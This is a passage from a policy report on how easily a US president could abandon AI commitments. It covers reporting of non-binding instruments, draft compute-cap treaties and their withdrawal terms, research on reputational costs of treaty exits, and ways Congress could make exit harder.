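Congress narrowed this gap in December 2022, with changes that took effect in September 2023. The State Department must now also report "qualifying non-binding instruments". An instrument qualifies if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant effect on American foreign policy, or if the chair or the senior minority member of either chamber's foreign affairs committee asks about it in writing. At least once a month, the department must send congressional leaders and those committees a list of new instruments, their texts and an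 explanation of the legal authority for each. It must normally publish the texts within 120 days after they become operative.

The September agreement with China seems to meet the test of significance. If it became operative on 26 September, the day both governments announced it, the department should publish the text by 24 January 2027. But the department could argue that there is no instrument to publish, only two governments' accounts of what their leaders discussed. That argument would be stronger for Shenzhen, for which there are no such accounts. A committee's senior Democrat could test the argument now with a letter, without waiting for the party to take control of Congress in January.

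The act also exempts non-binding instruments made under the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. The planned memorandum between the American and Chinese militaries would probably be exempt if it is not legally binding. The exemption does not obviously cover the Shenzhen understanding, because that came from the president, but an administration might try to apply the exemption to any later document that the Pentagon negotiated to carry out the understanding.

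Reporting only gives Congress information. The act does not require congressional approval for a political commitment or prevent a president from dropping one. A published text would still be useful, because members of Congress and foreign governments could point to the exact words a president had abandoned.

### How much is there to withdraw from?

In the strict legal sense, the United States has promised almost nothing on AI. A president who wanted to end every American commitment on AI could renounce the Council of Europe convention with one letter and drop the rest without formal notice. Congress would have no notice period in which to object, and courts would have none in which to hear a case. The president would also not be breaking any statute like Section 1250A.

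The president would not need to announce a decision, whereas when a president leaves a treaty, the date of notice is public. The United States could stop sending officials to the dialogue with China, or leave an alert unanswered, and the other government might not know for months whether this was policy or neglect.

Trump and Xi will have their next chance to make a firmer commitment at the G20 summit in Miami, where they are due to meet in mid-December 2026. They could sign a short memorandum on the incident channel that defines an incident, names the offices responsible and requires notice before either side closes the line. If they made it legally binding, it would probably be a sole executive agreement, which a later president could still end without Congress, but only openly and on a known date.

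## How fast could a president leave a binding AI treaty?

The United States has no binding AI treaty to leave, but researchers have proposed terms for one. The two proposals with the most detailed exit terms would both cap the computing power used to train an AI system. A departing country would have to wait twelve months under one and four under the other. Under either, a president who decided on inauguration day to leave could lawfully withdraw the United States within a year, unless Congress had passed a law to slow the exit.

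### Twelve months and a duty to give up the chips

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt progress towards AI that far surpasses humans. The United States and China would lead the treaty's members. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, a limit that several existing models exceed, and inspectors would monitor runs down to a hundredth of that size. Any cluster of chips more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. The treaty would also restrict research so that developers could not make up for the cap with better algorithms.

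Article XV of the draft sets no end date and includes the extraordinary-events withdrawal clause common in arms control treaties. A country that invokes the clause must give the treaty's technical body twelve months' notice, but it does not have to say what the events were, which the ABM Treaty did require.

During those twelve months, the withdrawing country must help inspectors certify that it will be unable to train or deploy AI systems above the treaty's limits once it leaves. It must also hand over all its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment, or make them permanently inoperable. The Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, decides who may take control of them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these duties go beyond any they could readily find in earlier treaties.

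Even after a country left, the remaining members could take "Protective Actions" against it if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. These include sabotage and military strikes, normally only after trade restrictions or sanctions have failed. The measures are this severe because if one country left to build superintelligence, others might follow, starting a race.

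Twelve months is long for a treaty on weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has a very similar extraordinary-events clause, requires 90 days.

### Four months, from the speed of construction

Finke starts from a different danger, that a country outside the treaty could catch up. He supposes that China and the members of NATO have joined, and that some other country has bought the chips for a training run at the limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. The members need to be able to leave in time to stay ahead, so the notice period should be no longer than the time the outsider needs to build the data centre.

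To estimate that time, he assumes the limit is roughly what one American data centre contributes to a current frontier training run. The shortest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data centre, which uses about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces, was twelve months. The fastest completed frontier facility took around four months to build, so he recommended four months' notice.

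That is close to a worst case. The research group Epoch AI, whose data Finke used, tracks large data centers through satellite images and permits. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that these sites take between just over a year and about 3.6 years from the start of construction to operation. If the outsider built at any of those speeds, twelve months' notice would be short enough. The outsider would also need a lot of money, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Finke adds that his figure assumes the members cannot reliably predict or prevent an outsider's build-up. If the members tracked chip sales, they could give notice before construction began.

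A lower cap would make the notice period much shorter. A thousand H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would perform 10^24 operations in about a month, and an outsider could put that many chips in an existing building. With the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft, Finke's method would therefore give a notice period of a few weeks at most, which would offer little protection.

Finke's treaty would also be temporary, lasting five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If the members could not agree on them, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. A president who disliked the cap near the end of the five years might only have to refuse the extension. Refusing to renew a treaty is not the same as withdrawing from it, so a law worded like Section 1250A would not obviously prevent this.

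He includes a right to withdraw mainly because a country outside the treaty might build frontier AI. If no outside country had a realistic chance of doing so, he would leave the right out.

### Why the proposals pull in opposite directions

Scher and colleagues treat the departing country as the danger, so they want the others to have plenty of warning. In Finke's scenario, the departing country is responding to a threat from a country outside the treaty, which benefits from every month of delay. A treaty could hardly set a different notice period for each case, because the extraordinary-events clause lets a country judge its own reasons for leaving, and a president who simply wanted to race could cite a foreign data centre as the threat.

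The proposals also differ on what members could do about an outsider while staying in the treaty. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, members could cut off its supply of chips, impose sanctions and, as a last resort, attack its data centres, so they would have less need to leave. Finke assumes that members cannot shut down one another's AI development and that a country outside the treaty might catch up. If he is right, a government that felt threatened might break a treaty with a twelve-month notice period instead of waiting out the year. Helfer, in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, describes the same trade-off for treaties in general. If exit is too easy, countries leave whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, but if it is too hard, they may refuse to join or break the rules when compliance becomes burdensome.

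The main data on notice periods come from *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau 2010). Helfer reports that 60% of the paper's random sample of 142 treaties had an exit clause, most often with twelve or six months' notice. Finke compares his four months with 86 agreements, presumably the ones with exit clauses, since 86 is about 60% of 142. Four months is at the 28th percentile, which is fairly short but not extreme. The comparison is loose, because most of the sampled treaties were bilateral and more than half of the security agreements had no exit clause.

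Their explanation for the differences is more useful here than the percentile. Notice periods tend to be longer when a treaty has an "enforcement problem", where a party can gain by cheating while the others comply. A cap on AI training has an acute enforcement problem, which supports the longer period. But the theory also predicts a waiting period like the Paris Agreement's when there is a "commitment problem", where a government may later want to abandon a promise that seemed wise when it made it. A change of president creates this risk, yet neither AI proposal makes members wait before they can give notice. Huikuri and Shim (2024) conclude in *Never Let Me Go* that the Paris exit clause "essentially muted" the real impact of the first American withdrawal.

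Negotiators may not want exit to be slow. Huikuri and Shim examined more than 2,500 investment treaties and found that capital-exporting democracies accepted longer commitments when the partner was less democratic. They wanted to bind the partner, but the same clause also bound them. American negotiators would face that dilemma with China. Meyer (2010), in *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law*, argues that a state expecting to become more powerful will often insist on easier exit or a larger share of the benefits. If Washington and Beijing each expected their position in AI to improve, both might prefer an exit that takes four months to one that takes twelve.

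### Leaving on inauguration day

Suppose a president takes office on 20 January 2029 and decides that day to withdraw from an international cap on training compute. The earliest lawful exit date depends on the kind of commitment and its notice period.

| Commitment | Steps | Earliest lawful exit | Days after inauguration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political commitment | None | 20 January 2029 | 0 |
| Executive agreement with four months' notice | Notice to the other parties on 20 January 2029 | 20 May 2029 | 120 |
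| Article II treaty with twelve months' notice | Notice to the other parties on 20 January 2029 | 20 January 2030 | 365 |
| The same treaty, plus a statute like Section 1250A | Notice to Congress on 20 January 2029, approval by Congress or two-thirds of the Senate, then notice to the other parties on 19 July 2029 | 19 July 2030 | 545 |

In this example, the Article II treaty outlasts the executive agreement only because it has a longer notice period. An executive agreement with twelve months' notice would also last until January 2030.

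The statute adds about six months if the president obeys it and gets the approval it requires. A president who ignored it and notified the other parties on the first day could leave the treaty on 20 January 2030, the same date as without the statute.

All four dates come before the midterm elections of 5 November 2030, so voters could not change Congress or the president before the exit took effect. If the treaty barred notice of withdrawal for its first three years, as the Paris Agreement did, and had entered into force shortly before the inauguration, the exit could be delayed until about the end of the president's term.

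The president might also stop complying before any of these dates by accusing another member of cheating, as Trump did when he suspended the INF Treaty at the same time as he gave notice of withdrawal. A secret training run by China would probably be a serious enough breach to justify suspending even a treaty with many members, and an accusation that China had carried one out could be hard to disprove quickly.

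### The dates against the pace of AI

Finke cites an estimate that American AI models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. That lead gives a rough sense of how much the withdrawal dates matter. Suppose a rival outside the treaty started seven months behind and kept advancing at its usual pace while American developers stood still. It would close a little over half the gap in four months, be five months ahead after twelve, and be almost a year ahead after the eighteen months that the statute requires.

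This exaggerates the harm of waiting. Under a cap on compute alone, American developers could still improve their systems with better data and algorithms, though Scher and colleagues' limits on research would prevent much of that. The comparison also doesn't apply to China if China is a member, because the cap would bind both countries during the notice period. The United States would lose ground only to countries outside the treaty or to members that cheated.

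The remaining members would worry instead that the notice period was too short for them to respond. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* says that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. A member that started building on the day of the American notice might not have a new site ready within a twelve-month notice period, and to have one ready within four months it would need to match the fastest construction on record. A member that already had large data centres running permitted AI services would be much better placed to respond.

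Building data centers would probably not delay the United States for long. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute than Google's entire lifetime* reports that SpaceX alone plans to add ten gigawatts of computing capacity in 2027, a target that analysts consider realistic. Even if SpaceX built only a fraction of that, a president in 2029 would probably not need new data centers before ordering a large training run.

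AI may also speed up its own development. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues cited forecasts from independent experts that AI research would be fully automated between 2028 and 2033, and warned that this might produce AI well beyond human ability within months or a few years. A president taking office in 2029 might have to decide whether to leave the treaty in the middle of that process. Twelve months is a normal notice period in diplomacy, but the balance of power in AI could then change completely in that time. This would make a president more tempted to leave and give the other members more reason to fear a withdrawal.

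### What a departing country could prepare

A country that has given notice of withdrawal is still bound by the treaty until the withdrawal takes effect, so what it may prepare in the meantime depends on what the treaty prohibits.

A simple cap on training compute would prohibit very little preparation for withdrawal. The United States could build data centres, buy chips, collect data and test new methods in training runs below the cap. Finke sees a similar problem when developers expect a fixed-term treaty to end, and suggests that members might have to extend the restrictions to cover preparations. They would have to agree to this before any member gave notice, because a departing country would be unlikely to accept new limits.

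Scher and colleagues' draft closes most of these routes. It prohibits or controls research on more efficient training and better AI chips, and inspectors would watch how large clusters were used. The Executive Council could also limit chip production to stop a country from stockpiling before it left. A country could still lawfully make some preparations, such as building power stations and empty halls, or developing AI for particular uses like drug discovery.

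A country that obeyed the draft's certification duty would have less computing power at the end of the twelve-month notice period than at the start. It would also be worse off than if it had stayed, because members may keep using their chips under supervision. A president who wanted to race to develop AI would have little reason to follow this procedure, since the country would lose the equipment that would make leaving worthwhile.

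Complying would also be difficult under American law. Private companies own most of the chips, and the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. Epoch AI estimates that the hardware for one gigawatt of servers costs about $30 billion. A president would need authority and a very large sum from Congress to buy and disable all the chips, unless Congress had provided for this when the United States joined the treaty.

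### Could anyone enforce the certification duty?

Article XV does not expressly make a country's exit depend on certification. If the United States gave notice and then refused to surrender its chips, it would violate the treaty, but the twelve months would keep running. Its partners could argue that the duty to surrender the chips arose before the exit and so survived it, but winning that argument would not get the chips surrendered.

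The draft's own procedures would be weak against the United States. An inspection of a suspected secret site requires consensus in the Executive Council, and Article XV does not remove a departing country from its seat. The United States could block such an inspection on its own territory during the notice period. China would run a separate verification effort and might discover a violation anyway. The council could then demand that the United States give up hardware, or call for sanctions, but these decisions would fail if they also needed American agreement.

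That leaves Protective Actions. The precedents Scher and colleagues cite are attacks on the Iranian and Iraqi weapons programmes and the UN sanctions on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test. All three targets were much weaker than the countries acting against them, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea. The Security Council could not impose sanctions on the United States, which has a veto. A strike on American or Chinese data centres would risk nuclear war, so a threat to carry one out would be hard to believe.

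The legal basis for an attack would also be doubtful. Under the draft, members promise not to retaliate against a justified Protective Action, but that promise would no longer bind a country that had left. The draft invokes the UN Charter's right of self-defence, which refers to an armed attack. Many states would deny that training an AI system is an armed attack, even if they considered it extremely dangerous.

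Scher and colleagues mention stronger technical measures, such as hardware that needs other countries' approval to keep working, but leave them out of the draft. Without such measures, the duty would work mainly against countries that the United States and China could jointly coerce. If either of those two left, the other would most likely respond by leaving too, and the notice period would give the second country a date to prepare for.

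## Do withdrawals cost the United States its partners' trust?

A president who can lawfully leave an agreement may still stay in it for fear that other governments will refuse to make another with the United States. That fear has some basis, because when a country leaves a treaty, the remaining members later join somewhat fewer treaties with it, even if its leader changes. But countries outside the treaty barely react, and governments have kept making agreements with the United States after each of its exits.

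### Whose reputation suffers?

*Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* (Downs and Jones, 2002) rejects the traditional theory that a state has a single reputation for keeping its word. Under that theory, if a state breaks an agreement on fishing, other governments trust it less on trade and defence too, so it has a reason to keep even agreements that have become inconvenient. Downs and Jones argue that the same state often keeps some kinds of agreement much more reliably than others, and that its partners would be irrational to ignore the difference. They compare the state to a teenager who has done good work for a neighbour for years and then makes a mess of building a website. The neighbour would not let him teach her daughter programming, but would still let him look after the house.

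In their account, breaking an agreement lowers trust in a state's other agreements only if they face similar pressures and the state values them no more than the one it broke. A government that gives up a valuable alliance when defence costs rise would presumably give up a less valuable one under the same pressure. Leaving a minor treaty, however, would be weak evidence that it would also leave the valuable alliance.

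Brewster (2009), in *The limits of reputation on compliance*, asks whom a country's reputation for compliance belongs to. Her example is the Bush administration's treatment of detainees at Guantanamo Bay, which many commentators thought had damaged America's reputation for obeying international law. If other governments blamed the administration, its successor could repair the damage fairly easily. If they blamed the voters who would support such policies, repair would take several elections. If they blamed a constitution that gives the president so much discretion abroad, only changing that system or building a long record of consistent practice would help.

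Partners' expectations may also matter. The political scientist Michael Tomz, who studied government borrowing over three centuries, argues that a country's reputation rises or falls when it acts contrary to what investors expect. If treaty partners reason as lenders do, an exit that a candidate promised throughout a campaign should damage trust less than one that nobody foresaw.

These theories differ most in what they predict when one president leaves an agreement and the next returns to it.

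| What partners think the exit reveals | After the exit | After the next president returns |
|---|---|---|
| The state's general reliability | Trust falls on every subject | Trust recovers gradually |
| Its reliability on one kind of agreement | Trust falls for similar agreements | Trust recovers as the state keeps similar agreements |
| The policy of one administration | Trust falls while that president is in office | Trust recovers almost at once |
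| What the voters will support | Trust falls | Trust recovers only after several elections |
| How much power the constitution gives a president | Trust falls for anything a president can end alone | Trust hardly recovers |

Brewster's argument gives reason to doubt that reputation will restrain a president. If partners blame the constitution for withdrawals, a president gains little trust by staying in an agreement and loses little by leaving. Even if they blame the state as a whole, most of the harm will come after the president has left office. Reputation could therefore fail to deter a president even when withdrawal would harm the country considerably.

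### What happened after 222 exits

Brewster also complains that scholars use reputation as an explanation that no evidence could refute. Schmidt (2023), in *Damaged Relations*, avoids this problem by testing predictions on which the theories disagree. The study covers 2,579 multilateral treaties listed in the United Nations' public register between 1945 and 2010. States joined these treaties 74,255 times and left unilaterally, while others stayed, only 572 times. Because one exit can prompt more, Schmidt concentrates on the 222 that came first.

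For each exit, Schmidt compares the members left behind with countries outside the treaty that had similar trade, power, level of democracy and past cooperation with the departing state. Schmidt measures cooperation by counting the treaties a country joins each year to which the departing state already belongs. Schmidt then subtracts the change among outsiders from the change among members to estimate how the exit affected members in particular.

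Over the seven years beginning with the exit, members joined 7.9% fewer treaties with the departing state, relative to outsiders. The gap was 5.3% one year after the exit and widened to 9.8% after four. The average treaty had about 25 members, which would have joined 368 treaties with the departing state over the seven years if nothing had changed. The 7.9% estimate implies that they joined about 29 fewer.

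The outsiders' behaviour did not change, even though withdrawals are public, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that a country has a single reputation. Schmidt's explanation is that members take the exit personally because they share the broken commitment, have to defend the treaty in public and bear the consequences of the departure. When Trump first left the Paris Agreement, the chair of the group of least developed countries called it a "betrayal". The prime minister of Australia, which did not belong to the Iran deal, only expressed regret at that exit and pointed out that Trump had long promised it.

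A change in a country's politics could cause both the exit and the cooler relations, in which case the exit itself may have done no damage. Schmidt tests this by pretending that each exit happened two years earlier and finds no significant fall in cooperation before the real one. That rules out a slow decline but not a sudden one. If a new president orders an exit on the first day in office, as Trump did with the Paris Agreement in 2025, partners may be reacting to the election as much as to the exit.

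In another check, Schmidt found that the effect was about the same whether or not the departing country's leader changed afterwards, so partners do not seem to blame only the administration that withdrew. A new US president who returned to an agreement would probably inherit some of the distrust.

The effect was also larger when a major power left, when the treaty had at least twenty members, and when the exit was from the founding document of an international organisation. Exits from economic and security treaties reduced cooperation on other subjects much more than exits from environmental and human rights treaties did. But only nine of the 222 exits were from security treaties, so this finding is based mostly on economic ones.

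Schmidt looked more closely at security by studying France's 1966 withdrawal from a NATO agreement on the status of allied forces. President Lyndon Johnson ordered American officials to avoid recriminations and reprisals. His secretary of state, Dean Rusk, nevertheless asked French President Charles de Gaulle whether the order for American troops to leave France included the dead in military cemeteries. Senior American and West German officials then pressed for tougher terms in negotiations with France. NATO's members joined fewer treaties with France until about 1970, the year de Gaulle died, and the rate returned to normal by 1972. In this case partners do seem to have blamed the leader, though Schmidt suspects that the quick recovery was unusual.

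The study's main weakness as evidence about American exits is its scope. The data stop in 2010, before the Iran and Paris withdrawals, and leave out treaties between two countries, such as the ABM and INF treaties. They also leave out political commitments, which include nearly everything the United States has promised on AI. The study counts each ratification equally, whether the treaty concerns road signs or nuclear weapons, so an 8% fall could mean that governments skipped a few minor conventions or that they refused the few agreements that mattered most.

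### Does a new president restore trust?

Iran is the closest thing to a test, because Trump left the nuclear deal and Biden tried to return to it. Before the exit, a survey by CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland, found that seven in ten Iranians thought Trump might well decide not to honour the deal. After Biden took office, only 37% thought the United States was likely to meet its obligations fully even if it rejoined, according to The Iran Primer's *Poll*. Yet 69% said Iran should comply if the Americans lifted sanctions. The University of Maryland concluded that the exit had made most Iranians more opposed to concessions that the other side might not reciprocate.

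If Iranians had blamed only Trump for the withdrawal, they should have trusted Biden more than they did. But the polls asked different questions at different times, so they can't show how much the withdrawal reduced trust. Iranians had expected the worst even before it, and by 2021 they had also lived through three years of renewed sanctions and come close to war with the United States. People in an authoritarian state may also be careful about what they tell pollsters.

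Experiments can isolate a cause better, but the most relevant ones tested the effects of American political divisions, not withdrawal itself. *The reputational consequences of polarization for American foreign policy* (Myrick 2022) reports a survey of 2,008 British adults conducted in October 2018, five months after Trump left the Iran deal. Some respondents read that Republicans and Democrats increasingly disagree about policy, some read that they increasingly dislike each other, and the rest read neither.

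Reading about policy disagreements made people less willing for Britain to join future agreements with the United States, by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. It also lowered their belief that the United States would be a reliable future partner by 0.22 points. These effects are small, but the text was short and Britain is one of America's closest allies. The same text did not significantly change what people expected of existing American commitments. Reading about mutual dislike had no significant effect on any of the questions. Partners seem to worry that the next election could reverse the policy. Most people who read neither text already believed that the United States no longer kept its commitments to foreign countries.

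Webley-Brown and Sukin (2025), in *Divisions at Home, Broken Promises Abroad?*, ran a broader experiment in Australia, India, Israel, Britain and the United States on American promises to protect allies with nuclear weapons. Which party held power made little difference to people's confidence in the promises, but signs of political division lowered it. Webley-Brown and Sukin warn that the damage could persist after the other party takes power, as it would if partners blamed the electorate or the political system.

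In two experiments by Renshon, Dafoe and Huth, one of them about a conflict between the United States and Iran, people judged a country heavily by its own record and moderately by its leader's. The leader's record mattered more when the leader had more influence over policy. An American president has almost complete influence over withdrawal, so a new president might get more credit on this subject than on others. But partners know that the new president's successor will have the same power.

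A withdrawal can also weaken support for an agreement at home, which makes a lasting return harder. *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?* (Good Authority, 2026) describes two political scientists' experiments on the Paris Agreement. In early January 2025, they told some Americans that experts expected the country to leave the agreement, and told others that it would probably stay or that the outcome was uncertain. Those told that an exit was expected supported the agreement less, especially if they were Republicans. When the researchers surveyed some of the same people again after Trump's announcement, support among Republicans had fallen by 9.3 percentage points, though other events in those weeks may have contributed to the drop.

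### What other governments did

No country followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement after the first American exit, and none appears to have done so since the second. This is some evidence that the exits did not destroy other members' confidence in the agreement. In Schmidt's data, by contrast, 350 of the 572 unilateral exits came after another state had already left, although the earlier departure need not have caused the later ones.

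Public opinion gave other governments little reason to follow the United States out of the Paris Agreement. The researchers writing in Good Authority also ran an experiment in Argentina, whose president had shown some interest in leaving. News of the American exit slightly reduced concern about climate change there but did not meaningfully change support for the agreement. The researchers think a cascade of withdrawals is unlikely.

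*Commitment-Failures Are Unlikely to Undermine Public Support for the Paris Agreement*, by Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer, reports similar results from earlier experiments. They surveyed 3,000 people in China and 3,007 in the United States, and told some of them that other countries were burning more coal. Support for the most popular version of a climate agreement fell by 12 percentage points in one case but stayed above 75%. Chinese opinion hardly changed. The experiments did not test reactions to treaty exits. They also did not measure trust in the countries that break agreements, and a government can stay in an agreement without the United States but still hesitate to sign another one with it.

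America's allies have hedged more visibly on defence, although the United States has not left NATO. In June 2025 NATO's members set a target of spending 5% of GDP on defence and related needs by 2035. The European Union had just created a €150 billion loan fund for buying weapons, which generally requires at least 65% of component costs to come from Europe. In July Britain and France declared that they could coordinate their nuclear forces.

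These measures are poor evidence about treaty withdrawal in particular. Trump had demanded the spending, and Russia's war in Ukraine gave Europe reason enough to rearm. The loan fund looks more like a hedge, because it steers money away from American suppliers, but it is also ordinary industrial policy. The nuclear declaration is the strongest evidence of distrust, since Europeans would have less need of a second nuclear guarantee if they fully trusted the American one. If allies are preparing for American unreliability, Trump's statements about defending them are probably a bigger reason than his exits from other agreements.

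China's opinion matters most for an agreement on AI. Chinese officials have long accused the United States of quitting treaties and organisations when they become inconvenient, but they appear to have said little in public about whether they would rely on an American promise on AI. The best clue to their view comes from the Chinese think-tank official who saw September's working-level contacts as a way to make relations depend less on the two leaders. A government might want this if it expected the current president or the next one to change course.

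The September agreement fits this reading, because China would lose almost nothing if the United States dropped it. But China may simply prefer not to bind itself. American officials also doubt Chinese promises, and have their own reasons to avoid a deal that would hurt the United States if China left.

### Do partners simply charge for the risk?

Sceptics can point to many agreements that followed American exits. Russia signed the Moscow Treaty during the notice period for the ABM withdrawal and signed another arms treaty, New START, in 2010, although The Moscow Times (2018) published an argument that the withdrawal had become a serious obstacle to other nuclear cooperation. Canada and Mexico signed a replacement for NAFTA in November 2018, after Trump had threatened to leave the original and left the Iran deal. Iran itself agreed a memorandum with him in 2026.

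Downs and Jones offer a reason for this. Where an agreement's benefits go only to participants, as in trade, reputation protects powerful states the most, because their partners value the relationship too highly to end it over one broken promise. Permanent punishment is also hard to sustain, because after a while both sides would gain from a new deal.

Some scholars even doubt that leaders pay much attention to past behaviour. They observe that leaders in a crisis talk more about an opponent's power and resolve than about its record. War on the Rocks' *What American Credibility Myth?* replies that this method is biased against finding that reputation matters. That seems right, since a leader's view of an opponent's resolve may already be based on its past behaviour.

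The list of signed agreements has a similar bias. As Myrick points out, researchers can see broken commitments but not negotiations that never began. They also can't tell from a signature what terms the partner would have accepted from a more reliable country.

A partner can protect itself by asking for larger or earlier benefits. Suppose it expects equal benefits from a deal in each of eight years, but thinks there is an even chance that a new president will end the deal after four. It can then expect six years of benefits on average. If it has to make all its own concessions at the start, it will want a third more each year to make up the difference, or it will want the United States to deliver everything in the first four years.

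Iran's behaviour suggests that it learned to bargain this way. Under the original deal, it shipped out most of its enriched uranium before the United States lifted sanctions. When Biden sought to return to the deal, each government wanted the other to comply first, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs. Iran wanted all sanctions lifted, including those Trump had added, before it went back to the deal's limits. The 2026 memorandum also left each side a fallback, since Iran would keep its diluted uranium and the United States would keep its sanctions laws.

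Cautious terms can also come from the United States itself. It wanted an expiry date in the replacement for NAFTA, which ends after sixteen years unless all three countries renew it. Researchers would need to compare many agreements made before and after US exits to tell whether American unreliability has generally made terms shorter or more reciprocal.

### Why the price could be higher for AI

When the United States withdraws from most agreements, its partners lose future benefits. A partner in an agreement to limit AI could also fall behind technologically. If it held back while American developers trained much stronger systems, and those systems sped up further research, it might never catch up.

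The risk of withdrawal can greatly affect whether a partner should agree to an AI limit. Let *B* be what the partner gains if the limit lasts, *L* what it loses if the other side leaves and gets ahead, and *p* the chance of that happening. Joining is worthwhile only if (1 − *p*)*B* is greater than *pL*. With a 20% chance of exit, the partner can accept a loss up to four times the gain. If the loss from falling permanently behind would be a hundred times the gain, the partner should refuse unless the chance of exit is below about 1%, which no American president could promise about a successor.

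This calculation treats staying out as safe. A government that thought an unrestrained race might end in catastrophe would accept a much higher risk of American withdrawal, because refusing the agreement would be dangerous too. *L* also depends on how long the partner keeps complying after the other side has stopped. If the partner can anticipate the withdrawal and resume its own training at once, it might lose months rather than its whole position.

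Partners would also have to decide which past exits are relevant. Under the test Downs and Jones propose, China should learn most from the ABM and INF treaties, because countries outside those treaties added to the pressure to leave, as they would with an AI limit. The Paris withdrawals are weaker evidence, because the costs that made Trump want to leave came from energy policy. But if China thinks the problem is the president's power to withdraw unilaterally, all of these exits are relevant.

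The fear of losing partners would probably restrain a president less on AI than on other issues. A country that withdraws from agreements risks being shut out of future ones, but a president who expected a decisive lead in AI might think the country would need fewer of them. Partners would also find it hard to shut the country out. Brewster observes that doing so is self-defeating when a problem can't be solved without that country, as with climate change. If the United States left an AI treaty and raced ahead, the remaining members would have more reason than before to want it back under limits.

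## What would make an AI agreement harder to abandon?

A foreign government worried that the United States might withdraw could ask for an Article II treaty, because one approved by two-thirds of the Senate looks firmer than a promise made by the president alone. These treaties last longer on average than other American agreements, but Senate consent may not be the reason. Congress has other ways to make withdrawal harder, some of which it has tried on other treaties. Researchers have also proposed safeguards that would rely on other countries or on AI chips.

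### Do Article II treaties last longer?

Nyarko (2019), in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, compared how long different kinds of American agreement stay in force. The study covers 7,966 agreements that the United States concluded between 1982 and 2012 and that appear in *Treaties in Force*, the State Department's register. Nyarko used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients live after a diagnosis, and counted an agreement as ended in the year it dropped out of the register. The method can also include agreements that were still in force when the study ended, even though their full duration was not yet known.

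Nyarko found that Article II treaties lasted significantly longer than executive agreements, even after controlling for the subject, the partner country, the president and how far the two parties shared control of the government. Nyarko attributes the difference to the political effort needed to win over the Senate. A president would make that effort only for a promise meant to last, so other governments can take the choice of a treaty as a sign that the United States is serious.

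*Introduction to the Symposium on Julian Nyarko* (Cohen 2019) points out that the register does not separate congressional-executive agreements from sole executive agreements. It adds that agreements Congress approved after seeing the finished text may last about as long as treaties. The short-lived agreements tend to be those that presidents made under general authority Congress had granted earlier. If so, a legislative vote on the specific agreement may matter more than a two-thirds Senate majority. That would be useful for AI agreements, because the Senate approved only 19 treaties during Obama's presidency.

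An agreement can leave the register for reasons unrelated to American reliability. It may expire on schedule, be replaced by a newer one, or end because the other country left. In *Samsons or Methuselahs?*, Swaine therefore warns against treating how long an agreement lasts as a measure of reliability. He notes that agreements also remain on the register even when a party has violated them or they no longer matter to anyone.

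In *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, Koremenos (2019) argues that Nyarko's study left out the most important variable, how long the parties wanted the agreement to last. Between 1957 and 1967, for example, the United States made four short agreements to sell surplus crops to Taiwan, changing the goods and quantities each time. Nyarko's method would count each expiry as a death, even though the cooperation continued. Among the 76 international agreements in Koremenos's random sample that included the United States, executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to have an end date and to cover subjects where conditions change unpredictably.

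A treaty may also survive because it requires little of its members. Koremenos gives the example of the convention against racial discrimination, a permanent treaty that required less change from the United States than a series of temporary coffee agreements did.

Another difficulty for the signalling theory is that the president often does not choose an agreement's form. American senators, not Soviet negotiators, insisted that SALT II be a treaty. Russia wanted the 2002 Moscow Treaty to be binding, but the demand for a Senate vote again came from senators. Swaine finds few cases in which a foreign government insisted on the Senate's consent.

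Nyarko's study is good evidence that treaties last longer than executive agreements, but only weak evidence that Senate consent protects them from a hostile president. Its data end in 2012, before Trump withdrew the United States from the INF Treaty and the Treaty on Open Skies, both of which the Senate had approved.

### What Congress can do

Galbraith suggests that when the Senate consents to a treaty, it could require legislative approval for withdrawal or allow withdrawal only for particular causes. For a treaty that caps AI training, those causes might be a secret training run by another member or a country outside the treaty approaching the cap. Kristen Eichensehr, whose work Galbraith cites, thinks the Senate can limit the causes but cannot require legislative approval. A president who dislikes either kind of condition cannot veto it and can only decline to ratify the treaty.

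A list of permitted grounds for withdrawal works only if someone other than the president decides whether one of them has occurred. In 2020 the president's own secretaries of state and defence certified that leaving Open Skies met the tests Congress had set. Conditions on withdrawal could also prevent a treaty from being approved. Galbraith points out that major agreements usually pass with the votes of legislators who barely favour them and may want the president to be able to leave easily.

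A statute like Section 1250A can protect an agreement of any form, and Congress can pass it years after the United States joins. An AI version would need broader wording than the NATO law, to cover a refusal to renew a fixed-term agreement, which Section 1250A doesn't mention, and a suspension on the ground that another member has cheated. Its main weakness is that the executive branch regards such laws as unconstitutional. A later Congress could also repeal it, and a ban on exit can't make an administration take part in inspections or answer an alert.

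Congress could also regulate how the executive branch decides to withdraw. Under the State Department's present procedure, the secretary of state or a delegate must approve the first steps towards ending an agreement, and officials should prepare a memorandum with the views of the relevant agencies. Galbraith suggests requiring that memorandum before any notice of withdrawal goes out, consulting Congress, or inviting public comment. An administration could adopt these rules itself, but its successor could cancel them, so she thinks a statute would last longer. The rules would be most useful against a hasty exit and would do little to stop a president who had promised for years to withdraw.

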